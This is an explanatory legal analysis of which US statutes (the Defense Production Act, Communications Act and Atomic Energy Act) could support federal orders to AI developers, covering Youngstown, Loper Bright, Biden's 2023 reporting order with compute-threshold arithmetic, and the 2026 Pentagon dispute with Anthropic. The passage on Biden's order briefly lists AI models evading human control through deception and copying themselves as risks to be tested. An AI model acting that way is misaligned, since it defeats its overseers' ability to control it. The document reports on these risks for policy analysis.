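# Legal authority for AI mandates under existing US law: the Defense Production Act, the Communications Act, the Atomic Energy Act and the major-questions doctrine

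## What counts as an AI mandate and how a presidential order gets legal force

An AI mandate, in United States law, is a legally binding command from the federal government to a private company about how it develops, tests, releases or supplies artificial intelligence. A company that disobeys faces a penalty or a court order, whereas one that ignores a request or drops a voluntary commitment may only lose some goodwill. Congress has enacted no general licensing law for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. A president who wants to command the companies that build them must therefore rely on older statutes. The main candidates are the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the president direct and support private industry for national defense; the Communications Act of 1934, which provides emergency powers over radio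 and wire communications; and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which sets secrecy rules for nuclear information.

The difference between a command and a request has practical weight, since control over model releases in 2026, under President Trump's June order, has gone ahead without a statutory mandate. Commands also differ a good deal among themselves, and the question whether "the president can regulate AI" has no single answer. Five sample orders keep the possibilities apart:

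- A reporting order obliges a developer to give the government information. The Commerce Department might require every company that trains a model above a set amount of computing power to file its safety-test results each quarter.
- A testing order obliges a developer to submit a model to the government and wait before releasing it. Federal evaluators might get 60 days to probe a finished model for help with cyberattacks, with no public release until they are done.
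- A stopping order halts training or caps its size. The president might forbid any training run above a fixed amount of computing until further notice.
- A supply order obliges a developer to provide a model to the government on the government's terms. The Defense Department might demand a version for military planning, ahead of commercial customers and free of the company's usual restrictions on use.
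- A secrecy order keeps research or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from publication. An agency might forbid a laboratory to post the weights of a model that gives expert help with weapons design.

### From statute to penalty

An executive order is a written directive from the president to the executive branch. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide. An order's legal force must come from either the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or a delegation, which is a grant of power by Congress in a statute. Orders that rely on the Constitution alone usually concern foreign relations or the military. A domestic order to private companies nearly always needs a delegation.

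The DPA shows how a president delegates a power granted by statute. Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information, require reports and inspect premises. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13603* (2012) delegates DPA powers to the heads of departments, and assigns section 705 to Commerce. Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes that order as the government's operating manual for the Act. The order is still the base text, though the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order No. 14391. Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) amended it in March 2026.

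A further order can then tell the department what to use the power for, as President Biden's 2023 AI order did when it told Commerce to collect reports from developers. The department issues a rule or survey to companies, which is usually the first document in the sequence that a company can violate. Under the statute, anyone who willfully fails to comply with section 705, or with a rule under it, risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to trouble a frontier developer, but the prison term might, as might section 706 of the Act, which lets the government ask a federal court to order compliance.

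In April 2020 President Trump used the same process to keep meat plants open during the pandemic. As Richards recounts, Trump found that meat and poultry met the DPA's criteria and directed the Secretary of Agriculture to take appropriate action to keep processors operating. Because the order was addressed to the Secretary, the legal pressure on the plants had to come from the Secretary's powers under the Act.

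Without a statute, the order still works as an instruction to federal officials, who answer to the president, but the agency has no power to make a binding rule and a prosecutor has no offence to charge. A mandate can also fail because the statute may have expired, the official may never have received the power, or the rule may go further than the statute does. Congress can sometimes supply the missing authority afterwards. When Alaska disputed whether President Harding had authority in 1923 to include submerged lands in a naval oil reserve, the Supreme Court held that Congress had ratified the order decades later in the Alaska Statehood Act. A later president can generally revoke an order, as President Trump did with Biden's AI order in January 2025.

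### The steel mills

The leading case on a presidential order issued without statutory authority is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In late 1951, during the Korean War, the steel companies and their union failed to agree on a new contract. President Truman referred the dispute to the federal Wage Stabilization Board, but the companies rejected its recommendations, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to start, Truman signed an order directing the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

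The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that such a seizure needs a basis in a statute or in the Constitution, and he found no basis in either. The order cited the "Constitution and laws of the United States" and the president's role as commander in chief, but named no statute. Black therefore saw it as carrying out a presidential policy in a manner the president had prescribed. He considered that lawmaking, which belongs to Congress.

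Later courts have relied more on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who thought that presidential power rises and falls with what Congress has done. Jackson sorted cases into three groups:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. Power is then at its maximum, and anyone attacking the action carries a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
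3. The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Power is at its "lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the action only by finding that Congress itself has no say in the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group, partly because of the DPA. Congress had passed the Act less than two years earlier for the Korean emergency, and it contained a procedure for taking property, which Truman had not used. The government's lawyers conceded that the seizure did not rest on the Act, and described its procedure as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Justice Tom Clark, who agreed with the result but not with Black's reasoning, went through the statutes one by one. The DPA provided for mediation of labor disputes, which Truman had tried and which had postponed the strike by 99 days. It allowed the government to seize land and buildings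 only through ordinary condemnation, a court proceeding in which the government pays for the property it takes. A different law, the Selective Service Act of 1948, did allow the president to seize a plant that failed to fill a defense order, but the government had not tried to follow its steps. In 1947, when Congress wrote the Taft-Hartley Act on labor disputes, it had considered a power to seize struck plants and voted it down.

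Having a statute on the same general subject weakened Truman's case, because Congress had set out a procedure and he had not followed it. An AI order that cites a statute without meeting its conditions runs the same risk. The DPA, for example, bars the president from using its priority and allocation powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without first finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met. The seizure procedure that Truman bypassed is no longer available, because it was in Title II of the DPA and only Titles I, III and VII remain in force.

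Evidence of danger did not supply the missing legal authority either. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting with two colleagues, relied on uncontradicted sworn statements, including the Secretary of Defense's warning that a stoppage would quickly curtail the production of weapons and ammunition. Vinson objected that the ruling left the president powerless when only the president could act. A defender of an emergency stopping order for AI would make much the same argument. It is a serious argument, but it lost in 1952 even though the government's evidence was about as strong as any government could hope to present. Jackson also rejected the idea that a commander in chief may take over an industry because the armed forces need its product, which bears directly on a supply order for military AI.

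The ruling leaves a little room for a president to act without authority from Congress. Clark believed that where Congress has prescribed no procedure, the president's independent power depends on the gravity of the situation, and Justice Harold Burton left open what a president could do about an imminent invasion or attack. It is an open question whether a runaway or stolen AI system could count as a comparable emergency. Such emergency power would be a poor basis for a lasting testing or reporting regime.

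### Who decides what the statute means

Most AI orders would cite a statute, and legal disputes would then be over what that statute means. For forty years, agencies had an advantage in such disputes. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 decision, a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the court would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over a federal fisheries rule. It held that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how agencies act and how courts review them, requires judges to use independent judgment about what a statute means, rather than defer to an agency because the wording is ambiguous.

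Suppose Commerce interpreted "services" in the DPA to include training an AI model. Before 2024, it might have won in court by showing that this interpretation was reasonable, but now it has to persuade a judge that it is the best one. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view, especially when the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the law and has kept to it since, but the DPA dates from 1950 and an interpretation that covers AI training would be new.

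*Loper Bright* still leaves room for broad executive power. The Court accepted that some statutes, on their best reading, leave a choice to the executive, and it gave words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" as signs of this. In such cases the judge decides the limits of the power and checks that the agency has reasoned properly within them. Section 705 of the DPA fits this description fairly well, since it covers information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administering the Act. Courts also still defer to an agency's factual findings, so they would give more weight to a finding that a certain model can write working malware than to a claim about what Congress meant by "services".

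### The first survey of the available statutes

A month after that decision, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, published the first systematic survey of what existing law could do. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded that the government would need new legislation to build a full oversight regime, one that would track and license AI hardware and the creation and release of frontier models. They also reviewed the statutes that might supply parts of such a regime, in descending order of relevance, and rated how likely the government was to use each.

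| Authority | What it allows | Likelihood of use for AI oversight, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DPA, Title VII | Collecting information from industry; approving voluntary agreements between companies | Already in use; reasonably likely to go further |
| DPA, Title I | Putting government contracts first; allocating resources | Reasonably likely |
| Export Administration Regulations | Licensing exports, including software and data | Already in use; likely to go further |
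| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Economic sanctions in a declared emergency | Already in use; may go further |
| Conditions on federal funding | Safety rules for those who take federal money | Reasonably likely |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Seizing or closing electronic devices in an emergency | Unlikely |
| Atomic Energy Act | Prohibiting disclosure of nuclear weapons data | Somewhat unlikely without new legislation |

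The ratings predict how likely each authority is to be used. Bullock and colleagues declined to estimate whether any use would survive in court, because too much depends on the details. They also deliberately included weak candidates to make the list complete. The DPA's high rating covers very different uses. They think using Title I to steer scarce chips toward developers that meet licensing conditions would be unprecedentedly aggressive. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they noted, the government used its priority powers to get more masks and ventilators made, never to prevent production, which is a much better precedent for an order to supply something than for an order to stop.

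Parts of the survey are also out of date. Its label "already in use" for Title VII referred to Biden's order, which is no longer in force. The survey gave September 2025 as the DPA's expiry date, but CBS News, in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, reported in October 2026 that the administration was turning to the Act to raise fuel output. Most important, the survey predates the Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff ruling, which concerned the emergency economic powers that the survey had listed among the promising authorities.

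### The order of questions

A lawyer handed a new AI order can take the questions in this sequence, and a clear failure at an early one often makes the later ones unnecessary:

1. What does the order command, and whom? Many orders bind only federal staff, whatever the press release implies.
2. Which statute does it cite, is that statute in force, and has the president made the findings it requires?
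3. Has the power reached the official who is using it?
4. Do the statute's words cover this command, on a judge's own best reading?
5. Is the claimed power of such vast economic and political significance that the major-questions doctrine applies, so that a court will demand clear authorization from Congress?
6. Does some other law stand in the way? A secrecy order runs into freedom of speech, and a supply order may require the government to pay.
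7. Who can sue, and how soon? The steel companies sued the Secretary of Commerce, not the president, and had their answer from the Supreme Court 55 days after Truman signed the order.

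## Ordering companies to report: section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Of the five sample orders, the reporting order has the firmest basis in existing law. Section 705 of the DPA lets the government collect information, and the Biden administration used it in 2024 to collect information from AI developers. No court ruled on that use before President Trump ended it, so the dispute over how far the section reaches still depends on its wording and on how Commerce had used it before.

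### What the section allows

The U.S. Code text applies to "any person", which the Act defines to include individuals, companies, associations and other organized groups, and state and local governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs most of the inquiries, interprets the term to also include universities and charities. The section therefore covers developers without defense contracts, including non-profit laboratories.

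The president can act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", which is broad enough to cover a questionnaire, a standing rule or a demand to a single company. The government may inspect a company's premises, property and books, take sworn testimony, and require the company to submit reports and keep records. A witness under subpoena may bring a lawyer.

The main limit on the president's discretion under section 705 is that the information demanded must serve to enforce or administer the DPA. In 2003 Congress added that this includes information for industry studies that assess the ability of the country's industrial base to support the national defense. The section requires no declared emergency or shortage. Congress has to keep renewing the DPA, but section 705 remains in force for two years after the rest of the Act expires.

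Before an inquiry starts, a competent official must define its scope and purpose, and the government must confirm that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The second condition could cause trouble for an AI order, because the leading laboratories already voluntarily let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, test their models (Ball and Frazier 2026, *Kicking the Tires*). A company ordered to provide the same evaluations could object that Commerce already has them. That objection would be weak, since CAISI's tests do not cover a company's training plans or internal results.

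If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government may not publish or disclose what it receives unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully leaks such information faces the same maximum penalty as a company that willfully refuses to answer. The law is less clear about sharing within the government. A 1953 paragraph expressly barred passing certain price-control data to other agencies, but Congress repealed it in 1992 and the remaining text has no such wording, so Commerce could probably show a developer's reports to the Defense Department.

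If a company ignores a subpoena, the government will probably ask a federal district court to order it to comply, and then to punish it for contempt if it disobeys the order. The section sets no limit on that punishment, so for a rich company contempt is a more serious threat than the $10,000 fine.

### What counts as national defense

Every use of section 705 depends on the Act's definition of "national defense", which covers much more than the armed forces. It includes programs for military and energy production, military or infrastructure aid to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness under the federal disaster-relief law (the Stafford Act) and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Critical infrastructure means physical or "cyber-based" systems whose loss would have a debilitating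 effect on national security, including economic security and public health.

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, traces how the definition grew. In 1950 it covered military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes an "ever-expanding definition" that presidents of both parties have used to subsidize favored industries. Presidents have tested its limits, and Mehra thinks they exceeded them with meat plants in 2020 and baby formula in 2022. But Congress wrote the broad terms itself, and a judge looking for the best reading has to start from those terms.

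The ability of a model to find and exploit flaws in a power grid's software fits fairly easily within critical infrastructure protection, and help with a biological weapon fits within homeland security. Bias in hiring software does not obviously fit any category. A reporting order is therefore easier to defend legally if it covers specific dangers rather than AI safety in general.

### The ordinary industry survey

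Commerce mostly uses section 705 for surveys, under regulations that BIS issued in the Federal Register (2015). Another agency, such as the Defense Department or NASA, requests a study of an industry. BIS and that agency choose whom to survey, and may include suppliers several steps removed from the finished product. The White House budget office reviews the survey before it goes out.

The questions typically cover employment, suppliers, customers, finances, manufacturing processes, business strategy, and research and development. Companies must answer them. On a page for companies that received a survey on drug ingredients, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns that a private non-disclosure agreement does not excuse a company from answering and that extensions generally last no more than two weeks. BIS can exempt a firm that has been in business for less than a year, so it could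 exempt some new AI laboratories.

The surveys continue under the current administration. According to Newsroom America, the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on November 16, 2026, to find out what holds back industrial 3D printing for defense. The trade article *The Pentagon and Commerce Department Solicit AM Data Nationwide* lists the survey's subjects, including capital spending, machine use, supplies of metal powder and other feedstock, and software. Congress plainly had this kind of inquiry in mind in 2003.

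Bullock and colleagues found that BIS assessed the American AI sector as early as 1994. Like the others, that assessment described an industry at one moment.

### The reporting duty of 2023 and 2024

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". It said this should be done "in accordance with the Defense Production Act", but didn't name section 705. The order defined such a model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological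 or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

Such companies had to report on:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those;
- results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to bring out a system's flaws and dangerous abilities, and the steps taken to meet safety objectives.

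Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology produced guidance on such tests, companies had to include any test results they had on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on using software to influence real or virtual events, and on a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters separately had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

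Commerce sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (Bloomberg Law, 2023) had predicted that the reporting duty would reach companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). Their reports would therefore have been hard to compare.

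In September 2024 Commerce proposed replacing the single survey with a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal kept the main threshold and changed several others.

| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations in training | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
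| Peak speed of a reportable cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Network speed within the cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of the cluster | A single data center | No single-site condition |
| Frequency of reports | "On an ongoing basis" | Quarterly |

Each quarter, a company above a threshold would notify BIS of relevant activities planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer. A company that dropped below the thresholds would still have to confirm, for seven quarters in a row, that it had nothing to report. BIS had to ask about the matters in Biden's order but could also ask about others.

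Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of one employee's time. This is a trivial amount of work for a frontier developer, which bears on whether a court would find that the rule raises a major question.

The rule never took effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. Commerce had not issued a final version of the rule by then. The rescission removed the president's instruction to collect the reports but left in place section 705 and the earlier order that delegates the power to Commerce, so a later president could start again without new legislation.

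### The thresholds in numbers

A common estimate of the computing needed to train a model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. Running one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need:

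6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

This is 20% above the threshold, so the developer would have to report. That result depends on Commerce counting a multiplication joined to an addition as two operations. A developer that counted the pair as one would get 0.6 × 10^26 and would not report.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction goes into the formula. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters at a time, training it on the same 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far below the reporting threshold. Commerce's definition of training also included later stages such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings are used to adjust the model, so a developer just under the threshold after its main training run could cross it during those stages.

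The cluster threshold refers to theoretical peak speed, which no real training run reaches. At 40% utilization, a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second performs 4 × 10^19 useful ones. The time it needs to reach the model threshold is:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

Training the trillion-parameter model would take about 35 days. The same cluster would reach the order's lower threshold for biological models in about 42 minutes. A cluster half the size would not have to be reported, but its owner could still use it to train a reportable model in 58 days, so the two thresholds would not always apply to the same companies.

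This arithmetic is practical because a developer can do it before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. However, it does not measure how dangerous the model is.

### Are safety tests industrial-base data?

The critics argue that Commerce's questions did not serve the purposes of the DPA, though they do not dispute that section 705 lets the department require a company to answer questions.

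In its 2024 notice, Commerce said that makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and security software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. It argued that the government therefore had to know who was building such models and whether it should stimulate more development. The government also had to know whether the models were reliable, because a failure in a weapon could kill people, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It had to prepare the defense industry for hostile use of the same technology as well.

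The argument about supply and reliability is close to the reasoning behind an ordinary survey, since a department that buys aircraft engines has good reason to ask how the manufacturer tests them. The argument about hostile use needs an extra step, because a model's ability to help a terrorist is not a capability of American industry in the usual sense. Commerce argued that the results would show whether the country needed new investment in defenses. That works reasonably well for biological weapons, because the government might respond by stockpiling medicines, and the statutory definition of national defense includes stockpiling. Commerce made its case harder by quoting only the first sentence of that definition. It left out the sentence on critical infrastructure protection, which supports questions about cyberattacks better than anything it quoted.

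Bullock and colleagues considered two popular objections to Biden's order "legally dubious": that the Act concerns production and not restriction, and that AI is not a national emergency. The statute's text supports their view, since a duty to report restricts nothing and section 705 requires no emergency. They were more troubled by the duty's indefinite duration. They also noted that in 1992 President George H. W. Bush thought collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" on people in business. That objection is now weak, because Congress expressly authorized industry studies in 2003 and did not confine them to wartime. The objection to permanent reporting is stronger. The words "regulation" and "reports" leave room for a recurring duty, but decades of one-off surveys would give a skeptical judge some evidence that the section has been understood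 more narrowly.

Some of the criticism has become less convincing. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called Biden's order an overreach, arguing that AI had very little provable connection to national defense. The group doubted that even the most advanced models could pose the risks the order listed, and noted that a prize for matching a gold medalist at the Mathematical Olympiad was still unclaimed. By May 2026, Ball and Frazier could cite a UK AI Security Institute finding that Anthropic's Mythos model could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours. An administration writing a reporting order today would find it much easier to show a connection to national defense.

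Mehra argues more carefully that the president may demand only information that helps administer the Act, which is meant to ensure that critical goods are available. In Mehra's view, AI was not in short supply, and Biden's demands looked like groundwork for future regulation. Mehra relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed an order President Clinton had issued under the law on government purchasing. The court looked for a clear "nexus", or connection, between the order and the statute's purposes.

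The nexus test is worth preparing for, but Mehra applies it partly to the wrong text. The concerns about fraud, discrimination, labeling and displaced workers come from the opening sections of Biden's order. Section 4.2 had its own stated aim, the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. The 2003 sentence on industry studies also does not require a shortage.

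Officials' remarks may have been a bigger weakness. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know systems were safe before their release, and that companies "need to meet that bar". When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the proposed rule, it called the information vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". Section 705 sets no safety standards or conditions for release. A company challenging the rule would have quoted both statements as evidence that Commerce was using a survey power to regulate AI.

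Ball and Frazier address a broader proposal, a review system the Trump administration was then considering that would give the government first access to frontier models. In their account, the DPA's strong powers are in Title I, on priority contracts, and Title III, on financial support for production. Title VII, which contains section 705, is a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials run the Act. The information power, they say, is meant to find weak points in supply chains that matter for war and similar emergencies. They conclude that a president would struggle to find clear authority in it for compulsory vetting of a model with little direct connection to a specific defense effort. They instead propose a voluntary window in which CAISI would test a model two or three weeks before its general release and the federal cybersecurity agency would help exposed organizations prepare.

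This argument is strong against compulsory vetting, because vetting implies a power to withhold approval and section 705 contains nothing like that. It is weaker against reporting. Ball and Frazier describe Biden's order as requiring companies to test their models, but section 4.2 of the order required only reports, including test results. And even if section 705 is administrative, Congress wrote it broadly.

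Section 705 probably supports a well-drafted reporting order, meaning one that names particular threats, explains how the answers would inform decisions under the DPA, relies on the whole definition of national defense, and records that no agency already has the data. Despite the criticism of Biden's order, Mehra expects courts to defer to a president who requires companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. A company might still raise the constitutional objection that the government is compelling it to speak, which does not depend on the DPA.

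### Test results, new tests and the model itself

Section 705 most clearly supports a demand for test results that a company already has. Such results are plainly information, and BIS surveys already ask about research and development. The government could also require the company to keep records of later tests, since the section expressly covers record-keeping. The company could still dispute relevance, which should be easier to show for results on cyberattacks or biological weapons than for results on, say, a chatbot's political bias.

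An order to run new tests has a much weaker legal basis. Section 705 lets the government obtain information, inspect and ask questions, but it doesn't mention making a company carry out an experiment. The government's best reply is that surveys already make companies produce new information. The BIS survey on drug ingredients, for instance, allows for questions that ask for forecasts. A judge might accept a short standard evaluation as a more laborious kind of answer, but weeks of expert work on attacking a model would be hard to describe that way. Mehra's suggestion that a president could use the DPA to make developers evaluate and train their models against hostile use is further from the text of section 705 than anything in Biden's order.

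The sample testing order includes a 60-day hold on release. Even if a judge allowed the tests, section 705 would not support the hold, because it does not give the government power to delay a product. The government also cannot get the hold through an injunction under section 706, which only enforces duties found elsewhere in the Act.

A demand for the model itself would have to rely on the power to inspect "property", or on treating the weights as "records". Neither reading is absurd, since weights are files on a company's computers and the section allows for companies handing over certified copies of their documents. The most defensible approach would be for federal inspectors to query the model on the company's premises and leave without a copy. Taking a copy is harder to justify because the weights are the product, not a description of it, and the power to survey aircraft makers does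 not entitle the Pentagon to an aircraft. Ball and Frazier find that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly" into any part of the DPA, which seems right for section 705. Biden's order required companies to report who held the weights and how they guarded them, but not to hand the weights over. To obtain the weights themselves, the government would have to look to Title I, which works through contracts.

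## Ordering companies to supply the government: priority orders under the Defense Production Act

Title I of the DPA lets the government make a company sell to it. The Defense Department alone uses Title I more than 300,000 times a year, according to Baker's *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021). These orders routinely put a military purchase ahead of a supplier's other work. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to remove Anthropic's limits on military use of its AI model, Claude. The government's right to dictate what a company sells, and on what conditions, is much less settled than its well-established right to have its orders filled first.

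### Priority and allocation

Section 101(a), titled *Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code, gives the president two powers. The priorities power lets the president require a company to perform contracts that are "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before any others. "For the purpose of assuring such priority", the president may also require any person capable of the work to accept such a contract. The allocation power lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as the president considers necessary or appropriate to national defense.

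The Act's definitions are broad enough to cover AI, so a company would fail if it argued that the Act covers only goods like steel and tanks. Materials include products and the technical information that goes with their use. Services include any effort needed to develop, produce, distribute or use an industrial resource or a "critical technology item". Rozenshtein (2026) notes in the Lawfare article *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that defense agencies already use priority orders for software and IT services.

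### How a rated order works

A priority-rated order is a government order that a company must accept and fill ahead of other customers' orders. Commerce runs the system for most industrial goods and services under a regulation that it last revised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024). An order goes through these steps:

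1. The Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security determines in writing that a program needs priority support for national defense. Each program has a code, such as A7 for defense electronics and communications equipment.
2. An agency with authority from Commerce places an order that carries a rating, either DO or the higher DX, and the program's code. The order must also give quantities and delivery dates, bear an authorized signature, and state that it is a rated order for national defense. "As soon as possible" does not count as a date.
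3. The company accepts or rejects the order in writing, within 15 working days for a DO rating and 10 for a DX. An emergency order can shorten this to 12 hours before an imminent hazard, or six hours after one has struck.
4. The company schedules its work to meet the delivery date, and postpones other customers if it has to.
5. The company places rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the order, and those suppliers do the same with theirs.

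DX orders come before DO orders, and both come before unrated orders. Suppose a developer can supply 100 units of computing in a month and has sold 80 of them to commercial customers. A DO order for 30 units would use the 20 spare units and take 10 from the commercial customers. If a DX order for 75 units then arrived for the same month, the developer would have to fill it first, leaving 25 units for the DO order and none for anyone else. When two orders have the same rating, the one with the earlier required delivery date goes first. A developer with enough spare capacity would not have to delay anyone, because the regulation requires rescheduling only when the company cannot otherwise deliver on time.

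A developer with a rated order must pass the rating on to its suppliers, which could give it priority with the cloud company whose computing it rents. Using the rating to buy servers would be harder, because the regulation lists computers "when not used as production items" among the goods that a rating does not normally cover. The developer might need special permission.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) lists the permitted grounds for refusal. A company must turn down a delivery date it cannot meet and offer the earliest date it can. It may also refuse on five other grounds, as long as it treats customers alike and Commerce has not directed otherwise.

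| Ground for refusal | Possible use by an AI developer |
|---|---|
| The buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment | The developer treats its usage policy as a regular term |
| The company does not supply the item or perform the service | The developer sells online access and does not supply model weights |
| The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years | The government wants an unreleased research model |
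| The buyer makes the item or performs the service itself | None against the Pentagon, since this ground excludes the US government |
| Filling the order would violate another Commerce order or rule under the DPA | An allocation order has already committed the same computing elsewhere |

The words "unless otherwise directed by Commerce" weaken all five grounds for refusing an order. Commerce and the Pentagon both answer to the president, so an administration could have Commerce remove a ground in a particular case. The company would then have to show that the statute itself does not support the order.

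A rated order ordinarily gets the government supplied sooner, at the same price and on the same terms as other customers. Under the regulation, a company may not charge more for a rated order, or impose different terms, than it would for a comparable unrated one. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its 2024 notice that companies also need not lower their prices or offer better terms for rated orders.

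A company that willfully refuses a valid order commits a crime. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, the maximum penalty is the same as for refusing to answer a section 705 survey.

### The liability shield in section 707

A developer that delays commercial customers' orders to fill a rated order may breach its contracts with them. Section 707 of the Act protects the developer from "damages or penalties" for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying, even if a court later finds the rated order invalid. According to the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*, section 707 is also one of the few parts of the Act that stay in force when the rest expires.

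This makes it safer for a company to obey first and sue afterwards. Rozenshtein expects a developer that objects to an order to comply under protest, to avoid the criminal penalty, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. The shield also makes it hard for the company to refuse the Pentagon on the grounds that a rated order would expose it to ruinous claims from its other customers.

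It is less clear whether section 707 covers harm done by the product itself. *Defending the Producers*, a legal article on compelled manufacturing, argues that the section should protect manufacturers from product-liability claims, but acknowledges that others read it differently. If the Pentagon compelled a developer to supply its ordinary model and the model misidentified a target, an injured person could argue that the injury resulted from a defect that predated the order, not from compliance with it. The developer would have a better defense if the government had ordered the change that caused the error.

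### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The Pentagon originally agreed to a contract with Anthropic that barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum directing that all the department's AI contracts include standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days. On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. According to Rozenshtein, Hegseth warned that the Act would let the government compel Anthropic to provide its technology on those terms. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted them for classified work.

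Anthropic refused. When the deadline passed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk instead of carrying out its threat to invoke the DPA, and the designation led to a separate lawsuit. Before the deadline, Rozenshtein had pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since a DPA order would imply that Claude was essential to national defense, while the designation would imply that the military should avoid it.

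The Pentagon therefore never had to specify its demand in a formal order or name the provision that supported it. Rozenshtein took the threat to concern Title I, since the government could not have obtained a product through the information powers that President Biden used. Under Title I, the Pentagon could have demanded priority access to the existing Claude, Claude without its usage restrictions, or a Claude retrained to drop its safeguards. The government's case gets weaker the more the product it demands differs from what Anthropic already sells.

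### Products a company does not ordinarily supply

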